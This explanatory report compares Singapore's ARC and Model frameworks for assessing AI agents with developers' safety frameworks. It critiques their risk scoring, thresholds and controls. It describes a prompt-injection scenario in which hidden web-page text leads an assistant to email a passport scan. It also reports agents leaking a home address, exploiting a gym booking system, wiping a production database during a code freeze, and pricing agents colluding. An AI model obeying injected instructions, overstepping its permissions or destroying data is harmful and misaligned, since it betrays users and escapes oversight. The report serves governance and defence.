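# Government frameworks for assessing AI agents, compared with developers' safety frameworks

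## What is an AI agent, and who assesses its risks?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal set by a user. It differs from a chatbot because it acts. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) gives the example of travel planning, where a generative model can write an itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings and check that they don't conflict with the traveller's other plans. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and automate office work. An agent with access to a customer database or payment system can change the wrong record or pay the wrong person.

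Governments have begun to publish frameworks for judging these risks. Singapore has two. GovTech, its public-sector technology agency, published the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (the ARC Framework), and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a national framework for all organisations (the Model Framework). AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have had their own safety frameworks since 2023, and these start from the model rather than the agent. The two kinds of framework share much of their vocabulary, but the word "capability" means something different in each.

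### The parts of an agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight parts of an AI agent. One example of an agent is a personal assistant whose owner types, "Find me a weekend in Penang in March for under 600 dollars, and don't clash with my sister's wedding."

The central component is the model, usually a large language model, which processes the request and produces text, including the text that triggers each action. The instructions describe the assistant's role and limits in ordinary language ("book economy fares only"). Memory holds information from outside the present request, such as the owner's dislike of early flights. A simple chatbot may also have a model, instructions and memory. Planning is the model's trained ability to turn a request into a series of steps, such as reading the calendar, searching flights, comparing hotels and paying. Tools let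 the assistant carry out the steps. For example, one tool opens the calendar and another charges the card. A tool can also be a second agent, such as one that handles only hotels. Protocols are the standard formats for these exchanges. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another.

The remaining two parts are for safety. Controls limit what the assistant can reach and do. For example, access to the calendar might be read-only, a guardrail (a filter that checks behaviour before, during or after an action) might block a suspicious booking site, and the owner might have to approve the payment. Logging and monitoring keep a record of each action, so that someone can later trace a mistake such as booking the weekend of the wedding. IMDA added these two parts to the list in version 1.5, in May 2026. The change was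 sensible, because the same model with the same tools poses a different risk when a person has to approve the payment.

The whole assembly, whether it contains one agent or several, is called an agentic system. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum, explains that an agent consists of one or more models plus tools, memory, feedback loops and users, and that it works in varying environments. A good score for the model alone is therefore not enough to predict how the agent will behave.

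Tools also expose an agent to attack by outsiders. A language model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words carry the owner's authority. An attacker can therefore hide a command in something the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a hotel's web page contains a line in white type on a white background, telling any AI assistant to email the guest's passport scan to a certain address. When the assistant opens the page to check the price, the hidden line enters the model's input along with the room rates, and the model may treat it as part of the task. If it does, and the assistant has an email tool and access to the folder with the scan, it can send the scan to the attacker.

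Hidden commands can reach an agent through web pages, and the World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) also lists emails and documents. An agent's exposure depends on what it reads. IMDA contrasts an agent that reads only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff with one that browses the open web. The damage depends on what the agent can do once the command has reached it.

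### An unsettled definition

There is no universally accepted definition of an agent. IMDA acknowledges this and instead describes features that agents commonly share, namely some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user-defined goal. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles on the governance of agentic AI and found two main approaches. One defines agents by their independent pursuit of goals. The other is based on moral agency and treats the system as the agent of a particular principal, the person or body for whom it acts. One of the reviewed articles found no clear legal definition as of the end of 2025. According to another, a bad definition may lead policymakers to choose the wrong policy.

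This matters for borderline cases. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper on evaluating and governing agents, classifies a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent. IMDA's framework covers only agents built on generative models, so it excludes an ordinary robot vacuum. The Forum's follow-up playbook, also titled *AI Agents in Action* (2026), offers a more useful test, which is whether someone can define success without specifying every step. If the whole path is fixed in advance, the system is automation. By that test the travel assistant is an agent, and a script that books the same Monday flight every week isn't. Many products will still be part agent and part automation because, according to IMDA, most of the agents that companies deploy combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

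### Action-space and autonomy

People who call an agent powerful tend to conflate its action-space with its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely humans are involved. An agent told to use its own judgment has a lot of autonomy even if it has read-only access, while one told to follow a detailed procedure has little, whatever its tools.

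IMDA credits the distinction between autonomy and action-space to the World Economic Forum's white paper, which calls action-space "authority" and rates it from read-only access to full administrative control. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has medium autonomy because it finds its own way around the mapped rooms of a home, but low authority because it can only sense, move and clean. A personal assistant needs far more scrutiny because it may work across several systems, open sensitive data and act in its owner's name.

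The World Economic Forum argues that both properties are design choices rather than fixed traits of the system. This makes the risk easier to manage, because a company that buys a model has little say over how capable it is but can remove its write access immediately.

IMDA plots the two dimensions for a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
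| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes independently |

The agent that can read everything but write nothing can't break any code, but it can still reach a wrong diagnosis. The safety of the agent that can change files with approval depends on the person approving the changes, and IMDA warns that people who have to watch agents continuously grow tired of alerts and come to trust the agents too much. The table also suits agents with a short list of tools better than it suits computer use agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. They can take any action a person could take by clicking and typing, and nobody can list all of those actions.

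For human involvement IMDA gives four levels, citing work published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

1. Agent proposes, human operates. The human reviews and approves every action.
2. Agent and human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the human can pause it or take over at any time.
3. Agent operates, human approves. The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a preset amount.
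4. Agent operates, human observes. The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

In the Penang example, the owner confirms the payment at the second level. At the third, the assistant contacts her only if there is a problem, such as a fare over her limit. At the fourth, she learns of the booking when the ticket arrives in her inbox.

### Two assessors, two meanings of "capability"

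Singapore's agencies wrote the two frameworks, but the deployer is responsible for assessing a particular agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use, whether it built the agent or bought it. It must consider what the agent could do wrong in the setting where it will be used. An agent that summarises internal meetings and one that executes financial transactions might run on the same model, but a mistake by the second would do far more damage.

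These failures can occur in everyday tasks. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports examples that Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave in October 2026. An agent handling a sale on an online marketplace gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Another exploited a vulnerability in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waitlist.

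A developer, by contrast, releases a model to customers whose settings it can't foresee, some of whom may mean harm, so it has to ask what the model could do in anyone's hands. Its safety framework is a published set of rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. Anthropic (2026) describes its own as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks, which do not include a leaked home address, however frightening that is for the seller.

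One organisation can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, develops models that its staff also use for practical work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates models and safeguards together at each stage, and considers what a model has access to as well as what it can do. The developer's question is therefore closer to the deployer's than it was in 2023.

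Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), who introduced the ARC Framework in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, use "capability" to mean an action that a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, such as a business transaction. The travel assistant has that capability if it can pay for the flight without help, and loses it if its owner removes the payment tool.

In a developer's framework, "capability", or more clearly "dangerous capability", means something a model can do, or help someone do, that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical if it can find previously unknown vulnerabilities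 in secure systems on its own, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Removing a payment tool from one customer's travel assistant doesn't change what the underlying model can do, and another customer can connect the same model to other tools.

So a system can have a capability in one sense and lack it in the other. A small, mediocre model that can run code has the ARC Framework's code-execution capability but may be useless to an attacker. A model with expert hacking skill might be deployed in a help desk that can only look up opening hours. The two senses overlap somewhat, because Khoo and colleagues also count planning as a capability, and planning depends at least as much on the model as on any tool. IMDA gives "capabilities" as another name for action-space.

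The gym case shows why a deployer can't ignore the developer's sense of the word. Presumably nobody gave that agent a tool for deleting other people from waitlists, but it had some access to the booking system and enough skill to find a weakness in it. A list of its tools and permissions would have understated what it could do, because the list would have left out the model's skill.

### The main documents, in order

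Developers published first, and the Singaporean documents on agents came about two years later.

- September 2023: Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, by Help Net Security's dating.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI published an updated Preparedness Framework.
- October 2025: The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore released an addendum on agents to its guidelines on securing AI systems.
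- November 2025: The World Economic Forum published its white paper on agents.
- December 2025: Khoo and colleagues published their paper on the ARC Framework.
- 22 January 2026: Singapore launched the Model Framework at Davos. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) covers both this launch and the October addendum.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy.
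- May 2026: The World Economic Forum published its playbook, and on 20 May IMDA published version 1.5 of the Model Framework, which it updated on 5 June.
- 8 July 2026: Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect.
- August 2026: OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
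- 7 October 2026: A Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, said that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for agents, as reported in CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).
- 14 October 2026: IMDA announced a Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems, as AsiaOne reported.
- 18 November 2026: OpenAI published its account of how it manages risk from training to deployment.

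## How does Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework assess an agent?

The ARC Framework is a method for organisations that run many agents and have few people qualified to assess them. GovTech's Responsible AI team developed it with feedback from Singapore's digital ministry and its Cyber Security Agency, according to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the project's 2025 landing page. Khoo and colleagues propose a shared list of risks because they consider studying every agent in depth unsustainable in the long run. A central governance team maintains the list and decides how serious a risk must be to require action. The developers of each agent look up the risks that apply to their system, score them, adopt the recommended controls for the serious ones and judge what risk remains.

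### Components, design and capabilities

Assessors begin by describing the system in terms of three elements. The components are the parts of each agent: the language model, tools, instructions and memory. The design is the way the agents fit together, which includes what each one may access and whether people can monitor the system and reconstruct its decisions afterwards. Every agentic system has components and a design, so the risks that come from them could arise anywhere. Capabilities vary from one system to the next. Khoo and colleagues list thirteen, in three categories:

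| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management; delegating to other agents; tool use |
| Interaction | Conversation in natural language; understanding and generating images, audio or video; official communication; business transactions; internet and search access; computer use; other programmatic interfaces |
| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems |

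Some of these names are misleading. Official communication means publishing something in the organisation's name, such as a letter to a regulator, without a human checking it first. Tool use means choosing among tools, so an agent whose only tool is a search engine lacks this capability.

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* explains that capabilities belong to the system as a whole, so if one agent out of six can run code, the system can run code. A later page on the same website, *Introducing the ARC Framework*, says that an agent with access to a terminal but no permission to execute commands doesn't have the code-execution capability.

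### Why capabilities and not tools

The framework starts from the actions an agent can take rather than the tools a developer connects to it, because tools and actions don't correspond one to one. Khoo and colleagues name four search services that let an agent do much the same thing, while a single connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, lets it either read proposed changes or commit its own. A rulebook with an entry for every tool would also be very long and soon out of date.

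GovTech Singapore's other reasons for focusing on capabilities are more practical. A governance team can give more scrutiny to agents that can do more, and less to the rest. People without technical training can also picture what might go wrong when an agent makes payments, whereas the name of a connector means little to them. GovTech's *About the ARC Framework* credits part of the idea to the economist Amartya Sen, who judged how well off people are by what they can do rather than by the goods they own.

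Khoo and colleagues also claim that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. This is true at best on average, since an agent that can only make payments may be far more dangerous than one that plans, converses, searches and draws pictures. Some capabilities are also much broader than others. An agent with computer use can do almost anything a person could do at the same machine, yet the framework lists only two risks for that capability, hidden commands on the screen and exposure of sensitive data. Assessors who tick "computer use" also need to tick every other capability the agent can reach through the screen, or they will miss most of what it can do.

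### The risk register

The shared list is called the risk register. Each entry names an element of the system, a way it can fail and the harm that could follow. The possible failures fall into three groups:

- Agent failure: the agent performs badly, is unreliable or pursues the wrong aim.
- External manipulation: an outsider tricks the agent, for example by prompt injection.
- Tool or resource malfunction: something the agent depends on breaks, is inadequate or falls into an attacker's hands.

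Khoo and colleagues call the resulting harms hazards and divide them into security and safety hazards. The security hazards concern data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and control over identities and access. For example, an agent might overwhelm a database with repeated queries. Under the register, this is an agent failure involving the file and data management capability, with hazards to applications and infrastructure. The safety hazards are illegal activity (including work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, other inappropriate content, danger to users, and misinformation.

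Some combinations don't make sense, such as a tool malfunction in a set of instructions. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short and credible, but it may leave out harms that nobody has yet seen or studied.

GovTech Singapore's draft *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks, 11 from an agent's components, 7 from its design and 28 from its capabilities, and recommends 88 controls for them. The three entries for the language model cover a model that an attacker has compromised, one that doesn't reliably follow its user's intentions, and one that is too weak for the job. No entry covers a model that is too skilled, such as one with an expert's knowledge of hacking, though the entry on unauthorised privilege escalation covers one possible result of that skill, an agent gaining permissions nobody gave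 it. Weapons appear among the hazards, but no entry deals with them specifically.

### Scores, thresholds and controls

Assessors give each applicable risk two scores from 1 to 5, one for impact and one for likelihood. The 2025 paper names the ends of the scales without defining each step. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* supplies definitions, which organisations are free to change:

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
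|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, major irreversible harm or criminal liability | Almost certain; happens regularly in similar systems |
| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm to people | Likely; has happened in comparable systems |
| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor harm such as stress | Possible under specific but achievable conditions |
| 2 | Loss below $10,000 and no harm to people | Unlikely; needs specific conditions, insider knowledge or a more capable attacker |
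| 1 | Minimal or none | Rare; needs a highly improbable combination of events or extraordinary resources |

The impact score depends heavily on the setting. A hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, may be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in legal work. The likelihood score depends more on the type of failure. For an attack, this includes factors such as how easily someone could repeat it and how much access they would need.

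The governance team then sets a minimum for each score, called the relevance threshold. A risk is relevant if its impact and likelihood both reach their minimums. Developers must address every relevant risk with controls, which either make the failure less likely or limit the damage. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* sorts controls into three levels. Developers must adopt Level 0 (cardinal) controls as written, and these "cannot be waived". They may sensibly adapt Level 1 (standard) controls. Level 2 (best practice) controls are good to consider, especially for high-risk systems.

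The framework has two Level 0 controls for prompt injection through malicious websites, both technical. The agent should get web content through a structured search interface instead of scraping pages, and a filter should check that content for signs of an attack. At Level 1, the agent should favour results from verified, high-quality sites. Reading the system card, the developer's published account of how it tested a model, is only a Level 2 control.

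In the last step, the team judges the residual risk. For example, a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one. If too much risk remains, the team must add measures, which needn't be technical. GovTech gives developers questions to consider at this step but no standard template, because it considers the answer too dependent on how the agent is used.

### The Researcher

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two imaginary systems. The first, Researcher, resembles the Deep Research products of OpenAI and Perplexity. It clarifies the user's question, makes a plan, searches the web and writes a report. Its capabilities are planning, conversation and internet access. 38 risks apply to it, including those from its components and design. The company in the example sets its thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

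One of the 38 risks is prompt injection through a malicious website. It scores 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could cause harm beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood, because the attack has worked in several real cases and the attacker needs no access to the system. These scores make the risk relevant. According to the paper's main text, nine other risks are also relevant, and the team must adopt or adapt the 17 controls associated with all ten.

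The scores in the paper's own appendix don't produce those totals. The appendix scores 27 different risks, one of them twice, and nine are relevant:

- an unreliable model
- tools that don't check their inputs
- errors that spread from one agent to the next
- offensive content
- unqualified advice
- controversial content
- hallucination
- prompt injection through websites
- unreliable websites

Only three of these are among the ten that the main text lists by number. Two of the ten are numbered 53 and 54, but the register stops at 46, and the appendix marks another two as not relevant. The most likely explanation is that the team renumbered the register and forgot to update the example. Khoo and colleagues repeated the ten numbers in the 2026 conference version. This doesn't necessarily invalidate the method, but anyone who tries to learn it by reproducing the example will get stuck.

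The appendix also makes it possible to see how much the threshold matters. Khoo and colleagues present it as the expression of a company's appetite for risk, so that a more cautious company sets it lower and manages more risks. These are the numbers of relevant risks that the appendix's scores give at different thresholds:

| Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Relevant risks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
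| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 (the company's threshold) | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 |

Lowering the likelihood threshold from 4 to 3 leaves the same nine risks relevant. Only one risk in the appendix scores exactly 3 for likelihood, and its impact score of 2 is too low for it to be relevant.

In this example, then, the scores matter more than the threshold, and assessors set the scores by judgement. GovTech's guide for developers has a third example, the Agentic Fact Checker, which GovTech staff built to check claims against the web and an internal knowledge base. Its assessors scored offensive content 1 for impact and 2 for likelihood because the tool was largely for internal use. For Researcher, the same risk scores 4 for both. But only the person who asked the question sees Researcher's output, and the appendix gives a different risk an impact of 2 for that reason. Another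 assessor could easily have applied the same reasoning to offensive content, which would have put that risk below the threshold.

### The Vibe Coder

The second imaginary system, Vibe Coder, lets people who can't program create simple web apps by describing them. It writes the code, runs the app locally so the user can preview it, then deploys it to a staging environment for testing before release. It has seven capabilities, four of which Researcher lacks: choosing among tools, running code, managing files and data, and managing systems. According to Khoo and colleagues, 48 risks apply and 25 are relevant at a threshold of 3 for both impact and likelihood.

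The worked example is the risk that the agent overwrites or deletes files or database tables. Its impact is rated 3, because the app never leaves staging but a deletion could still badly damage the system. Its likelihood is rated 4, because a Replit coding agent had already failed this way, reportedly wiping a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The register's controls for this kind of risk include keeping recoverable versions of files (Level 0) and requiring human approval for destructive changes (Level 1).

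The likelihood score of 4 is debatable. Khoo and colleagues describe this failure as relatively rare and not easily reproduced, which sounds more like a 3 or even a 2 on GovTech's later scale. With a 3, the risk would still be relevant for Vibe Coder's company but would not meet the stricter likelihood threshold of Researcher's company. With a 2, it would fall below both companies' thresholds. Whether the controls against deletion apply would therefore depend on one assessor's view of how often coding agents delete things.

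Khoo and colleagues attribute Vibe Coder's larger number of relevant risks partly to its greater powers and partly to its company's lower threshold. The greater powers are a good reason for more controls. The threshold's effect is harder to judge, because they give scores for only one of Vibe Coder's risks, and the same change of threshold made no difference for Researcher.

### Rare but catastrophic risks

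Suppose a finance department has an agent that makes payments, and an employee with inside knowledge could trick it into sending several million dollars abroad. On GovTech's scales, this risk scores 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. It falls below the thresholds of both imaginary companies, because one requires a likelihood of at least 4 and the other at least 3. A $20,000 billing error that scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood would be relevant to both.

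This order is wrong unless the billing error is much more likely than the fraud. An impact of 3 means a loss of at most $100,000 and an impact of 5 means a loss of more than $1 million, so the billing error would have to happen more than ten times as often to cost as much on average. The likelihood scale has no probabilities attached, so nobody can tell whether one or two steps on it represent a tenfold difference. Averages also understate the problem, because an organisation that can recover from many billing errors might not recover from one enormous fraud.

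The Level 0 controls only partly solve this, even though nobody can waive them. GovTech ties every control to at least one risk in the register, and in the worked examples the developers collect controls only for relevant risks. If the fraud isn't relevant, its Level 0 controls apply only if they also belong to another risk that is. Some do, such as logging all of the model's inputs and outputs, but not all. The framework would be clearer if GovTech stated that Level 0 controls apply to every system with the element in question, whatever the scores.

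A related problem is that an existing control can lower a risk's score so far that the assessment doesn't require the control. In Researcher's assessment, the risk of using a compromised model gets 1 for likelihood because the team already uses models from trusted providers, and the risk that a user's text will override the system's instructions gets 1 because the team already separates the two with markers. Both are Level 0 controls. With such low scores, the risks count as irrelevant and neither control is required, so a later team could remove them without breaking any rule the assessment produced. Assessors could avoid this by scoring each risk twice, first as if no controls were in place and then with them.

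The residual-risk step gives teams another chance to catch risks they set aside earlier, and the Agentic Fact Checker assessment suggests that this can work. The team judged six of the 35 risks relevant. It excluded the risk that an early mistake would spread through the system, because that risk scored 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood. Yet the team's residual risks included false information that spreads from one verification step to the next, and it planned to collect user feedback in response. It had found much the same problem again by thinking about the system as a whole, but nothing required it to do so. A hurried team could consider only what its controls had failed to fix and never revisit the risks it had set aside.

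GovTech's guidance for governance teams comes closest to a solution, in its sample thresholds:

| Type of organisation | Relevant if both scores reach | Also relevant, however unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative (such as healthcare, finance or government) | Impact 3, likelihood 3 | Impact of 4 or more |
| Moderate (such as e-commerce) | Impact 3, likelihood 3 | No exception |
| Aggressive (such as early-stage start-ups) | Impact 4, likelihood 3 | Impact of 5 |

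A hospital or a start-up that followed these would have to address the payment fraud, but an online shop wouldn't. It makes no sense for a moderate company to ignore a catastrophe that an aggressive one must address, so the omission is probably an oversight. GovTech also writes the Fact Checker's threshold as "3*3", which could mean a minimum of 3 for each score or a minimum product of 9. The fraud, with scores of 5 and 2, misses the threshold on the first reading but meets it on the second, because the product is 10. The best fix is to extend the exception for an impact of 5 to every organisation.

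Even that would help only with risks that someone has listed and scored correctly. Researcher is not a test of it, because none of Researcher's risks has an impact score of 5.

### Risks from combined capabilities

An agent can also be dangerous because it combines two or three capabilities that are fairly harmless separately. The travel assistant, for example, could leak a passport scan only because it could read web pages, open files and send emails. The register has separate entries for hidden commands on websites and exposure of sensitive data through files. Its entries for official communication cover misleading authorship and inaccurate promises. No entry describes the whole sequence, because each starts from a single element.

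Khoo and colleagues list such combinations of capabilities among the common residual risks but leave them out of the register. This is understandable, because thirteen capabilities make 78 possible pairs, and a register with an entry for each would be unusable. However, developers then have to find these risks themselves, in the one step for which they have no template.

An alert assessor can partly correct for this by giving prompt injection a higher impact score when a hijacked agent could do a lot. The controls listed for that risk would still mostly concern what the agent reads. Often a better remedy is to divide the work, so that the agent that reads the web can't open the files or send the emails. The register has a Level 1 control that limits each agent to the minimum permissions for its task, but it is listed under a different risk, overly permissive roles, which might not score high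 enough to count as relevant. A short list of known bad combinations, such as private data together with untrusted web pages and a way to send messages out, would catch many of these cases without 78 new entries.

### Later versions and use in government

The 2025 website divided risks into baseline risks, which came from components and design and applied to every system, and capability risks, which applied only to systems with the relevant capability. GovTech provided two lists of baseline controls. An organisation could enforce the shorter list for all its systems and either recommend the longer one or require it for its most important systems.

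The December 2025 paper kept the division in substance but turned it into the three elements, added monitoring to the design element and attached the three levels to individual controls. The change lost a true minimum, which is a short list that applies to all systems regardless of anyone's scores. Khoo and colleagues still describe components and design as the source of minimum standards for every system, but in their appendix only 3 of Researcher's 17 risks from those elements are relevant. The other 14 have no required controls of their own.

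The list of capabilities also changed. The earlier version included reasoning and problem-solving, and listed the risk that an agent might deceive people while pursuing other goals. The paper drops that capability, and the closest remaining risk is the general one that a model doesn't reliably follow its user's intentions. GovTech's guide for developers still uses the old list, so developers and governance teams who follow different pages of the website may start from different lists. The guide also recommends a "comply-or-explain" approach to controls, which is hard to reconcile with Level 0 controls that nobody may waive.

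GovTech Singapore expects an organisation to adapt the framework before using it widely. For example, a hospital might separate messages to patients from advice to doctors, and a company might specify that "require human approval" means a manager's approval for any transaction above $1,000. The process takes 6 to 12 months and includes trials on two or three systems. However, GovTech's *Implementing the ARC Framework* describes adaptation as useful but not strictly necessary, and says that an organisation can begin with the standard register.

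The clearest evidence of use inside government comes from a tool that automates much of the assessment. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web application that reads a description of an agent or its code, suggests its capabilities, and uses a language model to propose scores and reasons. People review and correct each step. In a small internal pilot, governance and engineering staff tried it on real agents that GovTech was assessing for deployment. They rated it 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all said it took less than half the time of a manual assessment. One participant found that it had missed a capability of his system, which is a serious mistake because the risks of a missed capability are never scored.

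GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) describes government trials of agents that search policy documents for officials and automate routine cybersecurity work. It presents the ARC Framework as GovTech's way of managing such systems, but doesn't specify which of them have been assessed. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, the national Model Framework also refers organisations to the ARC Framework for sample controls.

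The ARCvisor pilot measured whether staff liked the tool and agreed with its suggestions, not whether the register contains the right risks or the controls prevent harm. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework hasn't been evaluated empirically, and both papers leave validating the register to future work. Finding out whether the controls reduce incidents could take years, but GovTech could run a useful first test in a few days by having two teams assess the same agent separately and checking whether they identify the same relevant risks.

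## What does Singapore's national framework ask of organisations that deploy agents?

The Model Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It covers more ground than the ARC Framework, including contracts with suppliers and staff training, but leaves more to each organisation's judgement. IMDA sets no scores or thresholds and makes no control compulsory. Its advice has four parts, which it calls dimensions:

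1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. Choose suitable tasks for agents and limit what each agent can do.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. Decide who answers for what, and make sure that human approval doesn't become a formality.
3. Implement technical controls and processes. Build in safeguards, test the agent, release it gradually and monitor it.
4. Enable end-user responsibility. Tell people what the agent does, and train those who work with it.

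The framework asks organisations to revisit their risk assessments and the limits they set on agents as they learn more. If monitoring reveals an anomaly, for example, they should assess the risks again and perhaps tighten the agent's limits.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.5

The current version is 1.5. Singapore launched version 1.0 in January 2026. In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry called it the first framework in the world with a comprehensive guide for enterprises. It already had the same four dimensions and the same five types of harm, as Haylock (2026), in *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a summary from the law firm Mayer Brown, makes clear. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA made these main additions in version 1.5:

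- risks that come from the speed and complexity of agentic systems, or from several agents working together
- new risk factors, including the complexity of the system and the use of other companies' agents
- a clearer separation between the companies that supply agent platforms and those that build finished systems
- ways to check whether human reviewers are still paying attention
- advice on choosing controls and on managing changes to a running system
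- a warning that staff may lose the skills they hand over to agents
- more than a dozen case studies

The 5 June update added another case study, from the pharmaceutical company MSD. The changes fit within the original structure, so a company that had followed version 1.0 wouldn't have to start again. Most of the case studies come from the companies that did the work, so they are better evidence of what is feasible than of what prevents harm.

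Another revision seems likely. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that in October the government was considering stricter measures. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that a minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament in November that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents.

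### Five types of harm

IMDA considers the underlying risks of agents familiar, because agents are software built on language models and inherit the weaknesses of both. The difference is that an agent's mistakes become actions. IMDA lists five types of harm:

- Erroneous actions, such as booking a medical appointment for the wrong date.
- Unauthorised actions, such as going ahead without the approval that company policy requires.
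- Biased or unfair actions, such as favouring certain suppliers or job applicants.
- Data breaches, in which the agent reveals or wrongly changes sensitive data. An attacker may have tricked it, or it may have failed to recognise the data as sensitive.
- Disruption to connected systems, such as deleting a company's live code or flooding another system with requests.

The five categories overlap, since an agent that deletes live code has probably also made an error or exceeded its authority. The overlap matters little because nobody has to count cases by category. It matters more that the categories cover only agents that malfunction or that an attacker has hijacked. They leave out users who deliberately use an agent to cause harm, which is a central concern of the developers' frameworks.

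Speed makes each type of harm worse because an agent can finish acting before anyone notices a problem. Long chains of steps also make harm worse because an early error can affect later steps. In a supply chain, for example, an agent might invent a stock figure, which might then lead to orders that are far too large or too small.

Further problems can arise when several agents work together. Two agents may interpret the same request differently and work towards different goals. They may also have conflicting goals from the start, as when a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent blocks them. An organisation may also lose track of how many agents it has, which IMDA calls agent sprawl. Because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents, an organisation can't predict everything the group will do by testing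 each agent separately.

Collusion is the hardest of these for a deployer to detect. Pricing agents at rival companies could observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this in simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models. Each company could assess its own agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the agents' interaction and falls on customers. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still working out how far such risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

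### Factors instead of scores

To decide whether a task suits an agent, an organisation weighs the risk against the benefit. Like GovTech, IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. But where the ARC Framework asks assessors for two scores, IMDA gives factors that raise or lower each one:

| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Field and use | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
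| Impact | Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Needs customers' personal data, especially if it keeps them between sessions |
| Impact | Access to external systems | Uses only internal or isolated tools | Sends data to other companies' systems |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Can only read a database | Can change the database or operate a whole computer |
| Impact | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Sends emails to outsiders |
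| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Uses its own judgement at every step |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced policy on sharing data |
| Likelihood | Access to external systems | Reads material that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | Runs in-house, with full visibility | Comes from a vendor that discloses little |
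| Likelihood | System complexity | Works alone through a fixed sequence | Shares decisions and hands over work to other agents |

External access is listed as a factor in both impact and likelihood. The agent can leak secrets or overload another system through the data it sends out, which affects impact, and the data it reads can contain a prompt injection, which affects likelihood.

Assessors can check many of IMDA's factors. Two assessors may disagree about whether an attack deserves a 3 or a 4 for likelihood, but they can look up whether the agent is able to change the database. But IMDA gives no rule for combining the factors, so it is unclear, for example, whether an agent that follows a strict procedure but makes irreversible payments is riskier than one that browses the web freely but has read-only access. An organisation could use the two Singaporean frameworks together by citing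 IMDA's factors as reasons for its ARC scores. This would probably make the scores more consistent, and would at least show where assessors disagree.

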